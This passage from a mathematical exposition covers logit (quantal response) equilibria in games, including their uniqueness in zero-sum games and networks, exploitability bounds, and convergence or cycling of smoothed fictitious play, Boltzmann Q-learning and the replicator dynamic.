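Hofbauer and Hopkins reach this conclusion by another route, which covers every smooth cost of the kind described earlier and not just entropy. They count each player's payoff as the game payoff minus the cost, and add up what the two players could gain by switching. The total is a strictly convex function of (x, y) that equals zero exactly at the equilibria, and a strictly convex function has at most one minimum. (The same total also falls along the logit dynamic, which makes it useful for proving convergence.)

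Coordination games can have several logit equilibria. Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, gives an example with one population and two actions, where each action pays more the more common it is. Up to precision β = 2, the only logit equilibrium is an even split. Above that, there are three. At β = 3, the other two each put 93% of the population on one of the actions. Wang proves that any logit system has a single equilibrium when β times the strength of the feedback between strategies is below 2. In the worked game that strength is 2.5, so this test guarantees uniqueness only for τ above 1.25, whereas the KL argument covers every positive temperature.

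### The saddle-point form

The logit equilibrium of a zero-sum game is also the solution of a modified zero-sum game. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, work with the payoff

f(x, y) = x·Ay + τH(x) − τH(y)

which the row player maximises and the column player minimises. The row player's choice of x does not affect the last term, so the row player in effect maximises x·Ay + τH(x). As shown earlier, the maximiser is the logit response L(Ay). In the same way the column player's best choice is L(−Aᵀx). A pair is therefore a logit equilibrium exactly when it is a saddle point of f, meaning that no change of x alone raises f and no change of y alone lowers it.

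If each player received a bonus for their own entropy, the payoffs would no longer sum to zero. This form also subtracts the opponent's bonus, which restores the zero sum without changing either player's incentives. The saddle-point inequalities also make it easy to compare the logit equilibrium with the minimax equilibria.

### How far it lies from minimax play

At a logit equilibrium, x maximises p·Ay + τH(p) over all strategies p. A pure strategy has zero entropy, so for every row i

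(Ay)ᵢ ≤ x·Ay + τH(x) ≤ x·Ay + τ ln n

The row player can therefore gain at most τ ln n by switching. The column player can gain at most τ ln m, and so

exploitability ≤ τ(ln n + ln m)

The bound depends on the number of actions only through its logarithm. It is 9.2τ with 100 actions per player and 18.4τ with 10,000. In the 100-action game, a temperature of about 0.0011 is enough to guarantee an exploitability of 0.01. Cen and colleagues set the temperature to a quarter of the value this bound allows, which leaves room for an algorithm that stops before it reaches the logit equilibrium.

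The bound is loose, as the table for the worked game shows. An entropy of ln n requires a uniform strategy, but logit choice is uniform only when all actions pay the same, and then there is nothing to gain by switching. The exact gain follows from the identity uᵢ − uₖ = τ(ln xᵢ − ln xₖ). Let i be the best action and average over k with probabilities xₖ:

maxᵢ uᵢ − x·u = τ(H(x) + ln xₘₐₓ)

where xₘₐₓ is the probability of the most likely action. With two actions the right side never exceeds 0.278τ, against 0.693τ in the simple bound. With 100 actions the maximum is 2.63τ, against 4.61τ. It occurs when one action has a probability of 28% and pays 3.63τ more than each of the other 99, so the player knows which action is best but usually picks one of the many others.

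Both players can reach this worst case at once. If the payoff at row i and column j is uᵢ + vⱼ, each player's best action is the same whatever the opponent does, so the game is two separate decisions. Nguyen, Iverson and colleagues (2026), in *Tight rates of approximation of mixed Nash equilibria by entropy regularization*, use a reduction of this kind to split the worst-case error of the logit equilibrium in zero-sum games into two independent one-player problems.

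### The low-temperature limit

As τ falls to zero, exploitability does too, so the logit equilibria can only approach minimax equilibria. Many games have more than one minimax equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that the logit equilibrium selects a single Nash equilibrium in generic games, which exclude games whose payoffs satisfy some exact coincidence. In every zero-sum game, it selects the minimax equilibrium with the highest entropy.

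To prove this, let (xτ, yτ) be the logit equilibrium at temperature τ and (x\*, y\*) any minimax equilibrium. The saddle-point property gives f(x\*, yτ) ≤ f(xτ, yτ) ≤ f(xτ, y\*), or

x\*·Ayτ + τH(x\*) − τH(yτ) ≤ xτ·Ay\* + τH(xτ) − τH(y\*)

Let v be the value of the game. The minimax strategy x\* guarantees the row player at least v, and y\* holds the row player to at most v, so x\*·Ayτ ≥ v ≥ xτ·Ay\*. Removing these payoff terms from the inequality can only help it hold. After division by τ it becomes

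H(x\*) + H(y\*) ≤ H(xτ) + H(yτ)

At every temperature, then, the logit equilibrium has at least as much total entropy as any minimax equilibrium. Any limit of logit equilibria as the temperature goes to zero also has this property and is itself a minimax equilibrium, so it maximizes total entropy among the minimax equilibria. In a zero-sum game, any pair of minimax strategies is an equilibrium, and each player's minimax strategies form a convex set. Entropy is strictly concave, so only one strategy in each set maximizes it. All the limits are therefore the same pair of strategies, and the logit equilibria converge to it.

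The same principle holds outside game theory. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) describes it for the problem of moving goods from suppliers to customers at the lowest cost. As the weight on the entropy term goes to zero, the solution converges to the plan with the highest entropy among the lowest-cost plans. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) compares the equilibria that different game-solving algorithms find, and conjectures that algorithms with an entropy term select the maximum-entropy equilibrium. The proof above shows this for exact logit equilibria, but an algorithm may still end up elsewhere if it stops early or keeps its temperature too high. Other types of solver select different equilibria. For example, *Which Nash Equilibrium?* found that algorithms based on averaged regrets drift towards the boundary of the set of equilibria.

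Maximum entropy may not be a sensible criterion for selecting an equilibrium, because the selection depends on how many rows the matrix uses to describe the same choices. If matching pennies has a third row that pays 0 against either column, the row player can sit out. In a Nash equilibrium, the column player must still split evenly, but the row player may use any strategy that gives heads and tails equal probability, including always sitting out. The logit equilibrium gives each row probability one third at every temperature. If the matrix listed sitting out twice, as two identical rows, each row would get one quarter and the row player would sit out half the time, even though the strategic choices are the same.

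At positive temperatures, listing an action twice affects play even though it creates no new strategic options. Splitting row 2 of the worked game into two identical rows leaves the minimax probability of row 1 at 0.4, but at τ = 1 it moves the logit equilibrium from (0.489, 0.391) to (0.420, 0.474). Entropy is also only one of the perturbation functions a model can add to the payoffs. Hofbauer and Hopkins observe that when every strategy has the same value, noise leads to the strategy that maximises whichever function is used.

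### Rest points on the boundary

The Q-learning flow has rest points besides the logit equilibrium. Its equation for xᵢ' has xᵢ as a factor, so an action with zero probability stays at zero. Leonardos and colleagues point out that every corner, where each player uses a single action, is therefore trivially a rest point.

There are further rest points between the corners. Restricting each player to a nonempty subset of their actions gives a zero-sum game with its own unique logit equilibrium, where the flow also stops. An n-by-m game therefore has (2ⁿ − 1)(2ᵐ − 1) rest points, which is 9 in matching pennies and 49 in rock-paper-scissors. Of these, only the logit equilibrium of the full game gives every action a positive probability.

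Paths that start with every action in use never reach the others. Let R be the difference between the largest and smallest entries of A. An action's payoff is at most R below the player's average payoff, and the logarithmic terms in the flow add at least −τ ln xᵢ − τ ln n to its growth rate. The probability xᵢ must therefore rise whenever

xᵢ < exp(−R/τ)/n

In matching pennies R is 2, so at τ = 1 a probability below 6.8% always rises. At τ = 0.1 the threshold is about one in a billion, and a path can come so close to the boundary that it might appear to have reached a corner in a finite simulation. A player using logit choice with finite Q-values cannot start on the boundary either, because the formula gives every action a positive probability.

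### Unequal temperatures and rescaled payoffs

If the row player has temperature τ₁ and the column player τ₂, the saddle-point payoff becomes x·Ay + τ₁H(x) − τ₂H(y). The uniqueness proof still works, since the payoff terms cancel as before and leave τ₁ times one pair of divergences plus τ₂ times the other. The bound on exploitability becomes τ₁ ln n + τ₂ ln m. If both temperatures fall to zero in a fixed ratio, the limit is still the minimax equilibrium with the highest entropy, because each player's entropy has a separate maximum. *Thermal Min-Max Games* (2026) also gives each player a separate temperature. In its main model, the maximiser sees the minimiser's action before moving. When the players move simultaneously, its conditions are those of the logit equilibrium.

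In the worked game, much of the effect of one player's noise shows up in the other player's strategy:

| Row player's τ₁ | Column player's τ₂ | x₁ | y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.414 | 0.331 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.482 | 0.399 |

In the second line, the noisy row player is close to the minimax probability of 0.4, while the precise column player is far from it. A precise column player uses both columns only if their expected payoffs are nearly equal, which keeps x₁ near 0.4. A noisy row player plays row 1 as little as 41% of the time only if row 2 has a noticeably higher expected payoff, which requires y₁ to be well below 0.4.

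The uniqueness proof needs both temperatures to be positive. When τ₁ = 0, the row player's divergences drop out of the sum, and the argument shows only that y is unique. In the worked game, the rest point then has y₁ = 0.4 and x₁ = 0.4 + 0.081τ₂ until τ₂ reaches about 7.4, above which the row player always chooses row 1. Leonardos and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations of an asymmetric matching pennies game, where strong exploration by one player could push the other, who did not explore, to a pure strategy.

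Rescaling a player's payoffs has the same effect on the logit equilibrium as changing that player's temperature. If the row player's payoffs are multiplied by 10 and the column player's are left alone, the row player still ranks strategies the same way against every opponent, so the minimax equilibrium stays at (0.4, 0.4). But the logit equilibrium at τ = 1 moves from the first line of the table to the third, because the change is equivalent to cutting the row player's temperature to a tenth. Adding an amount that depends only on the opponent's action changes neither equilibrium, because it shifts the payoffs of all of a player's own actions equally.

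A rescaled zero-sum game is one that becomes zero-sum after changes of these two kinds. If both players have the same temperature, it has the same logit equilibria as a zero-sum game with unequal temperatures, so its logit equilibrium is also unique. Hofbauer and Hopkins note that rescaled zero-sum games include every game with two actions per player whose only Nash equilibrium is mixed.

### Zero-sum networks

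With three or more players, the zero-sum condition does not guarantee a unique logit equilibrium. For example, suppose two players both win when their actions match, and a third player, who has only one action, pays their winnings. The payoffs sum to zero, but the first two players are playing a coordination game, which has several logit equilibria at low temperatures.

The logit equilibrium is still unique in a zero-sum network, where each player chooses one action and uses it in a separate two-player game against each neighbour. The payoffs of all players together must sum to zero, although those within a single pair need not. The coordination game with a paying third player is not a zero-sum network, because the third player's payment depends jointly on the other two players' actions. Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*,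 proves that every zero-sum network has exactly one logit equilibrium at each positive temperature and that it uses every action. The proof is the KL argument with one equation per player, and the payoff terms again cancel in the sum because of an identity for these networks. Ma notes that this result is also part of a 2021 theorem by Leonardos and colleagues, which allows players to have different temperatures and payoff scales.

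The uniqueness of the logit equilibrium matters more in networks than in two-player games, because a player's payoff can differ between Nash equilibria of a network game, whereas it is the same in all minimax equilibria of a two-player game. Leonardos and colleagues simulated a chain of seven players who each gain by matching the next player and differing from the previous one, with a player whose strategy is fixed at each end. The game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, in which the odd-numbered players always choose tails and the even-numbered players are indifferent. Across 100 runs with no exploration, the even-numbered players ended at a different mixture each time. When only the first three players explored, players 4 and 6 still ended at varying mixtures. When all seven explored, with positive temperatures, every run reached the same logit equilibrium.

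## Why trajectories converge in continuous time

A zero-sum game has a single logit equilibrium at each positive temperature. In continuous time, under both the logit dynamic and the Q-learning flow, play that starts with positive probability on every action converges to that equilibrium. Uniqueness alone does not guarantee convergence, because a learning rule could circle the equilibrium forever or move away from it.

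The proofs for both flows use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every trajectory until play comes to rest. For example, a pendulum with friction swings back and forth, but its energy only falls, so it ends up hanging still. The proofs need small steps, a zero-sum game and a positive temperature for each player. Large steps can make play cycle even where the flow converges.

### A proof for the logit dynamic

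In the logit dynamic, x and y are the players' average past play, and each moves towards the logit response to the other. These responses are p = L(Ay) and q = L(−Aᵀx), so x' = p − x and y' = q − y.

Hofbauer and Hopkins measure how far each player's average play falls short of the best that player could do, counting the entropy bonus that leads to logit choice. The two shortfalls are

V₁ = [p·Ay + τH(p)] − [x·Ay + τH(x)]

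V₂ = [−x·Aq + τH(q)] − [−x·Ay + τH(y)]

V₁ and V₂ cannot be negative, because p and q are the strategies that maximise the perturbed payoffs. Both are zero only when x = p and y = q, which is the logit equilibrium. The Lyapunov function is V = V₁ + V₂.

One of the two reasons the row player's shortfall changes is that the column player's average, y, moves. This also changes p, but a small change in p has no first-order effect on the first bracket because p is already the best choice. The movement of y therefore changes the first bracket at the rate p·A(q − y) and the second at the rate x·A(q − y), so it contributes (p − x)·A(q − y) to the shortfall's rate of change.

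The other reason is that x moves towards p, which raises the second bracket at the rate (p − x)·(Ay − τ ln x). Logit choice makes Ay equal to τ ln p plus a constant, and the constant drops out because p and x both sum to one. The rate is therefore τ(p − x)·(ln p − ln x), which equals τ times the two KL divergences between p and x. Together,

V₁' = (p − x)·A(q − y) − τ[KL(p‖x) + KL(x‖p)]

The same steps for the column player, whose payoffs have the opposite sign, give

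V₂' = −(p − x)·A(q − y) − τ[KL(q‖y) + KL(y‖q)]

The zero-sum condition matters at exactly this point. Whatever the column player's movement adds to the row player's shortfall, the row player's movement takes off the column player's. When the two equations are added, the payoff terms cancel:

V' = −τ[KL(p‖x) + KL(x‖p) + KL(q‖y) + KL(y‖q)]

The right side is negative everywhere except at the logit equilibrium, so every trajectory ends there.

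Matching pennies at τ = 1 shows why the proof uses the sum of both players' shortfalls. Suppose the row player's average is 70% heads and the column player's is 60%, so that their logit responses are 60% and 31% heads. The row player's shortfall is 0.022 and the column player's is 0.178. The row player is moving towards its logit response, but the column player is moving towards tails so quickly that the row player's shortfall grows at a rate of 0.072. The column player's shortfall shrinks at a rate of 0.467, so the total falls at a rate of 0.395.

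For logit choice, the proof also gives a rate of convergence. The row player's shortfall equals τKL(x‖p) and the column player's equals τKL(y‖q), so V contains the same divergences as the bracketed sum in V', except the reversed ones. The reversed divergences are nonnegative, so V' ≤ −V, and V falls at least as fast as e^(−t) at any temperature. In smoothed fictitious play, t grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds, so V on the expected path shrinks at least in proportion to one over the number of rounds.

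Hofbauer and Hopkins prove convergence for every smooth cost of the kind that Hofbauer and Sandholm studied, not only entropy, because the argument uses only the strict concavity of the perturbed payoff in a player's own strategy. Hofbauer and Sandholm turn random noise into a cost and then use the same function to cover every smooth random-noise rule. Perkins and Leslie (2014), in *Stochastic fictitious play with continuous action sets*, extend global convergence under logit choice to zero-sum games in which each player picks a number from an interval.

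The proof also covers games that become zero-sum when one player's payoffs are rescaled. If the column player's payoffs are ten times too large, multiplying V₂ by one tenth restores the cancellation. Private penalties or rewards for a player's own actions move the equilibrium, but trajectories still converge. Suppose that in matching pennies the row player loses an extra 0.3 whenever they show tails. The payoffs no longer sum to zero, but giving the column player 0.3 whenever the row player shows tails would restore the balance. The column player cannot influence this transfer, so it does not change their incentives.

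### A proof for Boltzmann Q-learning

The Q-learning flow describes current strategies rather than averages, and Leonardos and colleagues prove convergence with a simpler Lyapunov function. Let (x̂, ŷ) be the logit equilibrium, and measure the distance from it by

D = KL(x̂‖x) + KL(ŷ‖y)

The row player's part changes at the rate −Σᵢ x̂ᵢxᵢ'/xᵢ. Substituting the flow from the earlier derivation gives

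(x − x̂)·Ay − τ(x − x̂)·ln x

At the logit equilibrium, (Aŷ)ᵢ − τ ln x̂ᵢ is the same for every action, so (x − x̂)·(Aŷ − τ ln x̂) = 0. Subtracting this zero from the line above leaves

(x − x̂)·A(y − ŷ) − τ[KL(x̂‖x) + KL(x‖x̂)]

The column player's part has the same form with the payoff term reversed. The payoff terms cancel once more, and

D' = −τ[KL(x̂‖x) + KL(x‖x̂) + KL(ŷ‖y) + KL(y‖ŷ)]

The right side is the sum of −τD and a term that is never positive, so D' ≤ −τD. The distance from equilibrium therefore falls exponentially, at a rate of at least τ.

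This bound implies that D shrinks at a rate of at least α per round at every temperature, because one unit of the flow's time lasts τ/α rounds. The guaranteed rate per unit of the flow's time is lower at low temperatures only because each unit covers fewer rounds. With α = 0.01, D shrinks by a factor of at least e, about 2.7, every 100 rounds, whether τ is 1 or 0.1.

In a zero-sum network, the cancellation takes one more step. With two players, the payoff terms are the sums of both players' payoffs at the strategy pairs (x, ŷ) and (x̂, y), and each sum is zero. With more players, the terms mix payoffs from different strategy profiles, so the zero-sum condition doesn't apply to them directly. Leonardos and colleagues use an earlier theorem that payoffs in these networks can always be redistributed between a player's separate games, without changing any player's total, so that each pair of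 neighbours plays a constant-sum game. The terms then cancel pair by pair.

Smoothed fictitious play and Q-learning are the same system in different variables, but each proof covers cases the other does not. The KL proof covers starting Q-values that no belief about the opponent would produce. In matching pennies, for example, any belief gives heads and tails payoffs that sum to zero, but an optimistic player might start both Q-values at 5. This difference does not affect choice, because it shifts both values equally. In games with more rows than columns, however, some starting Q-values differ from the payoffs under every possible belief in ways that do affect choice. The shortfall proof covers cost functions other than entropy, and its Lyapunov function V can be calculated from current play without knowing the equilibrium.

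### Circling on the way in

The Lyapunov functions show that play arrives but not what route it takes. Close to the rest point, a linear approximation gives the route. Let u = x − x̂ and v = y − ŷ be small gaps in the logit dynamic. Then

u' = (1/τ)C₁Av − u, v' = −(1/τ)C₂Aᵀu − v

The matrix C₁ describes how sensitive logit choice is to payoffs. It has x̂ᵢ(1 − x̂ᵢ) on the diagonal and −x̂ᵢx̂ₖ elsewhere, and C₂ is defined the same way for the column player.

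The terms −u and −v shrink everything by a factor of e^(−t). To see what the other terms do, leave these two out and differentiate the first equation again:

u'' = −(1/τ²) C₁AC₂Aᵀ u

Hofbauer and Hopkins point out that C₁ and AC₂Aᵀ are symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues on the relevant directions, so the eigenvalues of their product are real and at least zero. Call one of them ω². The equation is then that of a frictionless pendulum, which swings at the frequency ω/τ and neither grows nor decays. With the shrinking restored, the eigenvalues of the full system are

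−1 ± iω/τ

The real part is −1, so the gap shrinks like e^(−t) at every temperature. The imaginary part grows in size as the temperature falls, so play turns faster. In matching pennies ω = 1 exactly, so the eigenvalues are −1 ± i/τ. In the previous section's worked game, ω is 1.22 at τ = 1 and 1.20 at τ = 0.1.

One full turn in matching pennies takes 2πτ units of time, and the gap shrinks to a hundredth of its initial size in ln 100, or about 4.6, units.

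| τ | Share of the gap left after one turn | Turns until the gap is 1% of its size | Rounds per turn in Q-learning, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.7 | 628 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 1.5 | 314 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 7.3 | 63 |
| 0.01 | 94% | 73 | 6 |

At τ = 1 the spiral is barely visible, because play covers 99% of the distance before it completes one turn. At τ = 0.1 it circles more than seven times before getting that close. The gap falls to 1% after about 460 rounds of Q-learning in every line. An observer who watched only 60 rounds at τ = 0.1 would see nearly a full cycle and might reasonably conclude that play never settles. In the last line a turn takes about six rounds, too few for a flow to describe play reliably.

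Smoothed fictitious play makes the same number of turns for the same reduction, but each turn takes more rounds than the last. The total number of rounds played grows by a factor of e^(2πτ) with each turn, which is 1.9 at τ = 0.1 and 535 at τ = 1. After 1,000 rounds at τ = 0.1, the next turn takes roughly another 870.

These counts rely on a linear approximation that holds only when payoff differences are no larger than about τ. In matching pennies at τ = 0.1, this means the players' averages must be within about 2.5 percentage points of an even split. Farther from an even split, logit choice is nearly a best response, so the averages move no faster than they would towards a pure strategy, and each turn takes longer.

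Circling at low temperatures also requires a mixed minimax equilibrium. If each player has one clearly best action at the equilibrium, logit choice puts almost all the probability on it when τ is small. The entries of C₁ and C₂ then shrink much faster than τ, so the frequency ω/τ goes to zero and play moves straight to the rest point.

### Games that are not zero-sum

Without the zero-sum condition, a general payoff matrix B for the column player, whose rows are that player's actions, replaces −Aᵀ. The linear approximation becomes u'' = (1/τ²)C₁AC₂Bu, again before adding the shrinking. The eigenvalues of C₁AC₂B no longer have to be real and negative. If one of them is neither zero nor a negative real number, one of its square roots has a positive real part r, and the corresponding eigenvalue of the full system has real part r/τ − 1. The rest point is therefore unstable at every temperature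 below r.

Hofbauer and Hopkins prove a converse of the convergence theorem. If a game has an isolated equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, and the corresponding rest point is stable under every smooth cost function at arbitrarily low noise, then the game is a rescaled zero-sum game. In any other game with such an equilibrium, the players can shift their strategies in directions ξ and η for which ξ·Aη and η·Bξ are both positive. Changing the cost function changes C₁ and C₂, which can be any symmetric matrices that are positive on the relevant directions. Hofbauer and Hopkins choose them so that small deviations from the rest point in the direction (ξ, η) grow.

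The theorem is about the whole family of cost functions, so it doesn't show that logit learning fails in every game outside the class. Hofbauer and Hopkins cite simulations by Glenn Ellison and Drew Fudenberg suggesting that a significant share of games with three actions per player and a mixed equilibrium have an equilibrium that is stable under at least some perturbed rule. The proof also needs cost functions that random payoff shocks cannot produce, because such shocks always make the off-diagonal entries of C₁ and C₂ negative. Hofbauer and Hopkins conjecture that the theorem still holds when only random shocks are allowed, but they had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

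So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, extend this line of work to any number of players and give the condition an economic meaning. They call an equilibrium uniformly stable if it passes a test on the second derivatives of the payoffs, which guarantees that small deviations do not grow under a broad class of learning rules. If a mixed equilibrium fails the test, some smoothed best-response rule can never settle arbitrarily close to it, however small its steps. If the equilibrium and all the strategies near it pass, no nearby joint deviation makes every player better off, leaving out the part of each player's payoff that depends only on the others. Two-player zero-sum games always have this property, because any gain for one player is a loss for the other.

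A game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964 fails the test, and its trajectories cycle. Each player has three actions. The row player gets 1 if the actions match, the column player gets 1 if its action comes right after the row player's in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, and all other payoffs are 0.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
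| Row 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time, and each gets 1/3. If the row player shifts to probabilities of (0.53, 0.23, 0.23) and the column player to (0.43, 0.43, 0.13), both payoffs rise to 0.363 because the players land less often in the three cells where neither wins.

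In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) describe how play cycles instead. From row 1 and column 1, the column player prefers column 2. Then the row player prefers row 2, the column player prefers column 3, and so on through the six cells in which somebody wins. Under both exact best responses and the replicator dynamic, play leaves the neighbourhood of the equilibrium and converges to this cycle. They prove that the same cycles of this kind are always stable under both dynamics. In particular, a cycle is stable whenever no player can gain by leaving it.

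Sufficiently noisy logit choice stabilises Shapley's game. At the equal mixture, C₁ and C₂ both multiply a small shift by 1/3, and AB moves each action's probability one place along. The eigenvalues of AB on such shifts are the two complex cube roots of one, and the largest real part among their square roots is 1/2. The growth rate is therefore 1/(6τ) − 1, so the equal mixture is unstable at any temperature below 1/6. At sufficiently low temperatures, there is no other logit equilibrium for play to settle on. Hofbauer and Sandholm give Shapley's game as an example where stochastic fictitious play can fail to converge.

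The KL proof partly extends to other two-player games at high temperatures. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) proves that Q-learning in any two-player game converges to a unique logit equilibrium if both players' temperatures exceed half of ‖A + Bᵀ‖, the largest factor by which the matrix A + Bᵀ can stretch a vector. In a zero-sum game this matrix is zero, so any positive temperature is enough. In Shapley's game the norm is 2, so temperatures above τ = 1 guarantee convergence.

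A direct calculation for Shapley's game narrows the gap between the values of τ where play is known to converge and those where the rest point is known to be unstable. The payoff terms in D' no longer cancel, but they add up to at most half the sum of the squared distances ‖x − x̂‖² and ‖y − ŷ‖². Each player's pair of divergences is at least twice that player's squared distance. D therefore still falls whenever τ > 1/4, and play converges from every interior start. The rest point repels nearby play when τ < 1/6.

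The result of Hussain and colleagues also shows that logit learning can still converge when payoffs are only approximately zero-sum. For example, if ‖A + Bᵀ‖ = 0.1, play converges at any temperature above 0.05. The converse theorem concerns the limit as the noise goes to zero, so it doesn't rule out convergence at a fixed temperature.

In a network, Hussain and colleagues multiply the threshold by the largest number of neighbours any player has. A ring of 1,000 players therefore needs no more exploration than a ring of ten, but the threshold grows with the number of players in a network where everyone plays everyone. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) found a similar dependence on payoffs in numerical work on large random games. Q-learning reached a unique rest point at high temperatures in every type of game tested. Below a critical temperature, games in which the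 players' payoffs were nearly uncorrelated occasionally produced limit cycles. The critical temperature rose as the players' payoffs became more aligned.

Three players can cycle with only two actions each. In James Jordan's version of matching pennies, player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. Hofbauer and Hopkins cite a proof by Michel Benaïm and Morris Hirsch that the perturbed best-response dynamic cycles in this game. With payoffs of 1 and −1, the calculation used for Shapley's game gives a threshold of τ = 1/2.

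The logit dynamic can also converge outside the class of zero-sum games. When the players' interests coincide, as in a coordination game, Hofbauer and Hopkins show that the common payoff plus the entropy terms rises along every trajectory, so play converges to the set of logit equilibria. Almost every game with two players and two actions each is either a rescaled zero-sum game or a rescaled game of common interest, so cycling under the logit dynamic requires a third action or a third player.

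### When only one player explores

The remaining condition is that both players have positive temperatures. If the row player's temperature is zero in the Q-learning flow, the row player follows the replicator dynamic while the column player explores at temperature τ₂.

Leonardos and colleagues simulated this case in an asymmetric version of matching pennies. The row player's payoff matrix is A = [[2, −2], [0, 2]], and the column player's payoffs should be −2 times the row player's. The paper misprints the column player's matrix, with the column player's own actions as rows, as [[4, 0], [−4, −4]]. With that matrix, the column player's second action always gives −4 and the first gives at least 0, so neither player would mix. The matrix B = [[−4, 0], [4, −4]] satisfies the paper's condition A + ½Bᵀ = 0 and gives the equilibrium the paper states, in which the row player uses the first action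 one third of the time and the column player uses theirs two thirds of the time.

The simulated trajectories cycled when neither player explored, but converged at all three positive temperatures shown when only the column player explored. The same happened in rock-paper-scissors, where the paths spiralled slowly inwards at the lowest temperatures.

The theorem of Leonardos and colleagues assumes that every player explores, so it does not cover these runs, but its KL identity goes most of the way. When the row player's temperature is zero and the rest point uses every action, as it does in the asymmetric game for τ₂ below 5.8, the row player's divergences drop out:

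D' = −τ₂[KL(ŷ‖y) + KL(y‖ŷ)]

The distance now stops falling whenever y = ŷ, even if x is still far from x̂. Every row earns the same against ŷ, so the replicator dynamic leaves x unchanged, and y stays at ŷ only if ŷ is the logit response to x, which makes the pair a rest point. Any trajectory that keeps moving must therefore leave y = ŷ, and the distance then falls again, so the trajectory eventually settles.

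The explorer in effect supplies the friction for both players. In ordinary matching pennies the linearised flow has eigenvalues

−τ₂/2 ± i√(1 − τ₂²/4)

as long as τ₂ is below 2. The gap shrinks at half the rate it would if both players explored at that temperature. Above 2 there is no more circling, and further exploration slows convergence. The slower part of the gap shrinks at a rate of 1 when τ₂ = 2 but only 0.21 when τ₂ = 5, because a column player who chooses almost at random hardly reacts to the row player's mistakes.

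In a network, play can fail to converge when only some players explore, because those who don't may have each other as opponents. The simplest example has four players in two separate pairs, each playing matching pennies. If only the first pair explores, it settles while the second circles for ever. The seven-player chain of Leonardos and colleagues, described earlier, shows a weaker failure in a connected network. The three explorers reached the same strategies in every run, but players 4 and 6 did not. Leonardos and colleagues write that partial exploration can produce limit cycles in networks, but in this experiment play depended on where it started.

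## Cycling when past payoffs are never discounted

The convergence proofs for the logit dynamic and the Q-learning flow rely on terms that come from discounting. Exponential weights has no such terms, because the player adds up payoffs and never lets old ones fade. As derived earlier, logit choice on these totals gives the replicator dynamic:

xᵢ' = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay], yⱼ' = yⱼ[x·Ay − (Aᵀx)ⱼ]

One unit of time in this flow is τ rounds. Play circles a mixed equilibrium without ever getting closer to it, and it can be chaotic even in games as small as rock-paper-scissors. The averages of past play still converge.

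### A distance that stays constant

Let (x\*, y\*) be an interior minimax equilibrium, meaning one that gives every action a positive probability. Measure the distance from it as before, by

D = KL(x\*‖x) + KL(y\*‖y)

The row player's part changes at the rate −Σᵢ x\*ᵢxᵢ'/xᵢ, which equals (x − x\*)·Ay. The column player's part changes at the rate x·A(y\* − y). The terms x·Ay cancel in the sum, which leaves

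D' = x·Ay\* − x\*·Ay

At an interior equilibrium every row earns the value of the game, v, against y\*, because the row player would otherwise drop the worse rows. The first term is therefore v for any x. Likewise, the second term is v for any y, so D' = 0 and the distance never changes.

In matching pennies, let p and q be the two players' probabilities of heads. Since D is constant, p(1 − p)q(1 − q) is also constant. If play starts at 70% heads for the row player and 60% for the column player, the product stays at 0.0504, and each player's probability of heads swings between 28% and 72%. The exploitability of current play never falls below 0.44. If the players have different temperatures, the conserved quantity is τ₁KL(x\*‖x) + τ₂KL(y\*‖y).

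The linear approximation near the equilibrium shows the same thing. With small gaps u = x − x\* and v = y − y\*, the replicator dynamic becomes

u' = C₁Av, v' = −C₂Aᵀu

where C₁ and C₂ are the matrices from the previous section, evaluated at the minimax equilibrium. Its eigenvalues are ±iω, with no real part, so small gaps turn without shrinking. The same calculation for the Q-learning flow adds −τu and −τv to the right-hand sides and gives −τ ± iω. (The two values of ω differ slightly if the logit equilibrium lies away from the minimax equilibrium.) In matching pennies ω = 1 for both flows.

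Larger cycles take longer. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, suggest using this as a behavioural test. They compare the standard replicator dynamic with a version that scores an action by the logarithms of the opponent's probabilities instead of by its expected payoff. In matching pennies, every cycle of the logarithmic version takes the same time, while the period of the standard version depends on the size of the cycle. For the standard version the period works out at 4K(k), where k = 2pₘₐₓ − 1, pₘₐₓ is the highest probability of heads on the cycle, and K is the complete elliptic integral of the first kind:

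| Highest probability of heads | Time per cycle, in units of τ rounds |
|---|---|
| Just above 50% | 6.3 |
| 72% | 6.6 |
| 90% | 8.0 |
| 99% | 12.1 |
| 99.9% | 16.6 |

If a player is almost certain to show heads, the total payoff for heads is much larger than the total for tails. Each round can reduce the difference by at most 2, so the larger it is, the longer the player takes to start favouring tails.

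### Recurrence

Matching pennies has two state variables, so fixing D leaves a closed curve and play repeats exactly. Rock-paper-scissors has four, so fixing D leaves a three-dimensional surface, on which play need not repeat exactly. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that if a zero-sum game has an interior equilibrium, almost every trajectory is still recurrent.

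The proof tracks the differences between a player's totals. For logit choice, the row player's differences are the log-ratios zᵢ = ln(xᵢ/x₁), which change at the rate (Ay)ᵢ − (Ay)₁. This rate depends only on the column player's strategy, so changing the row player's zᵢ does not directly affect its rate of change. The same holds for the column player. A flow with this property can stretch and bend a set of starting points, but it preserves the set's volume. Every zᵢ also stays within fixed bounds, because D is constant and would become infinite if any probability went to zero.

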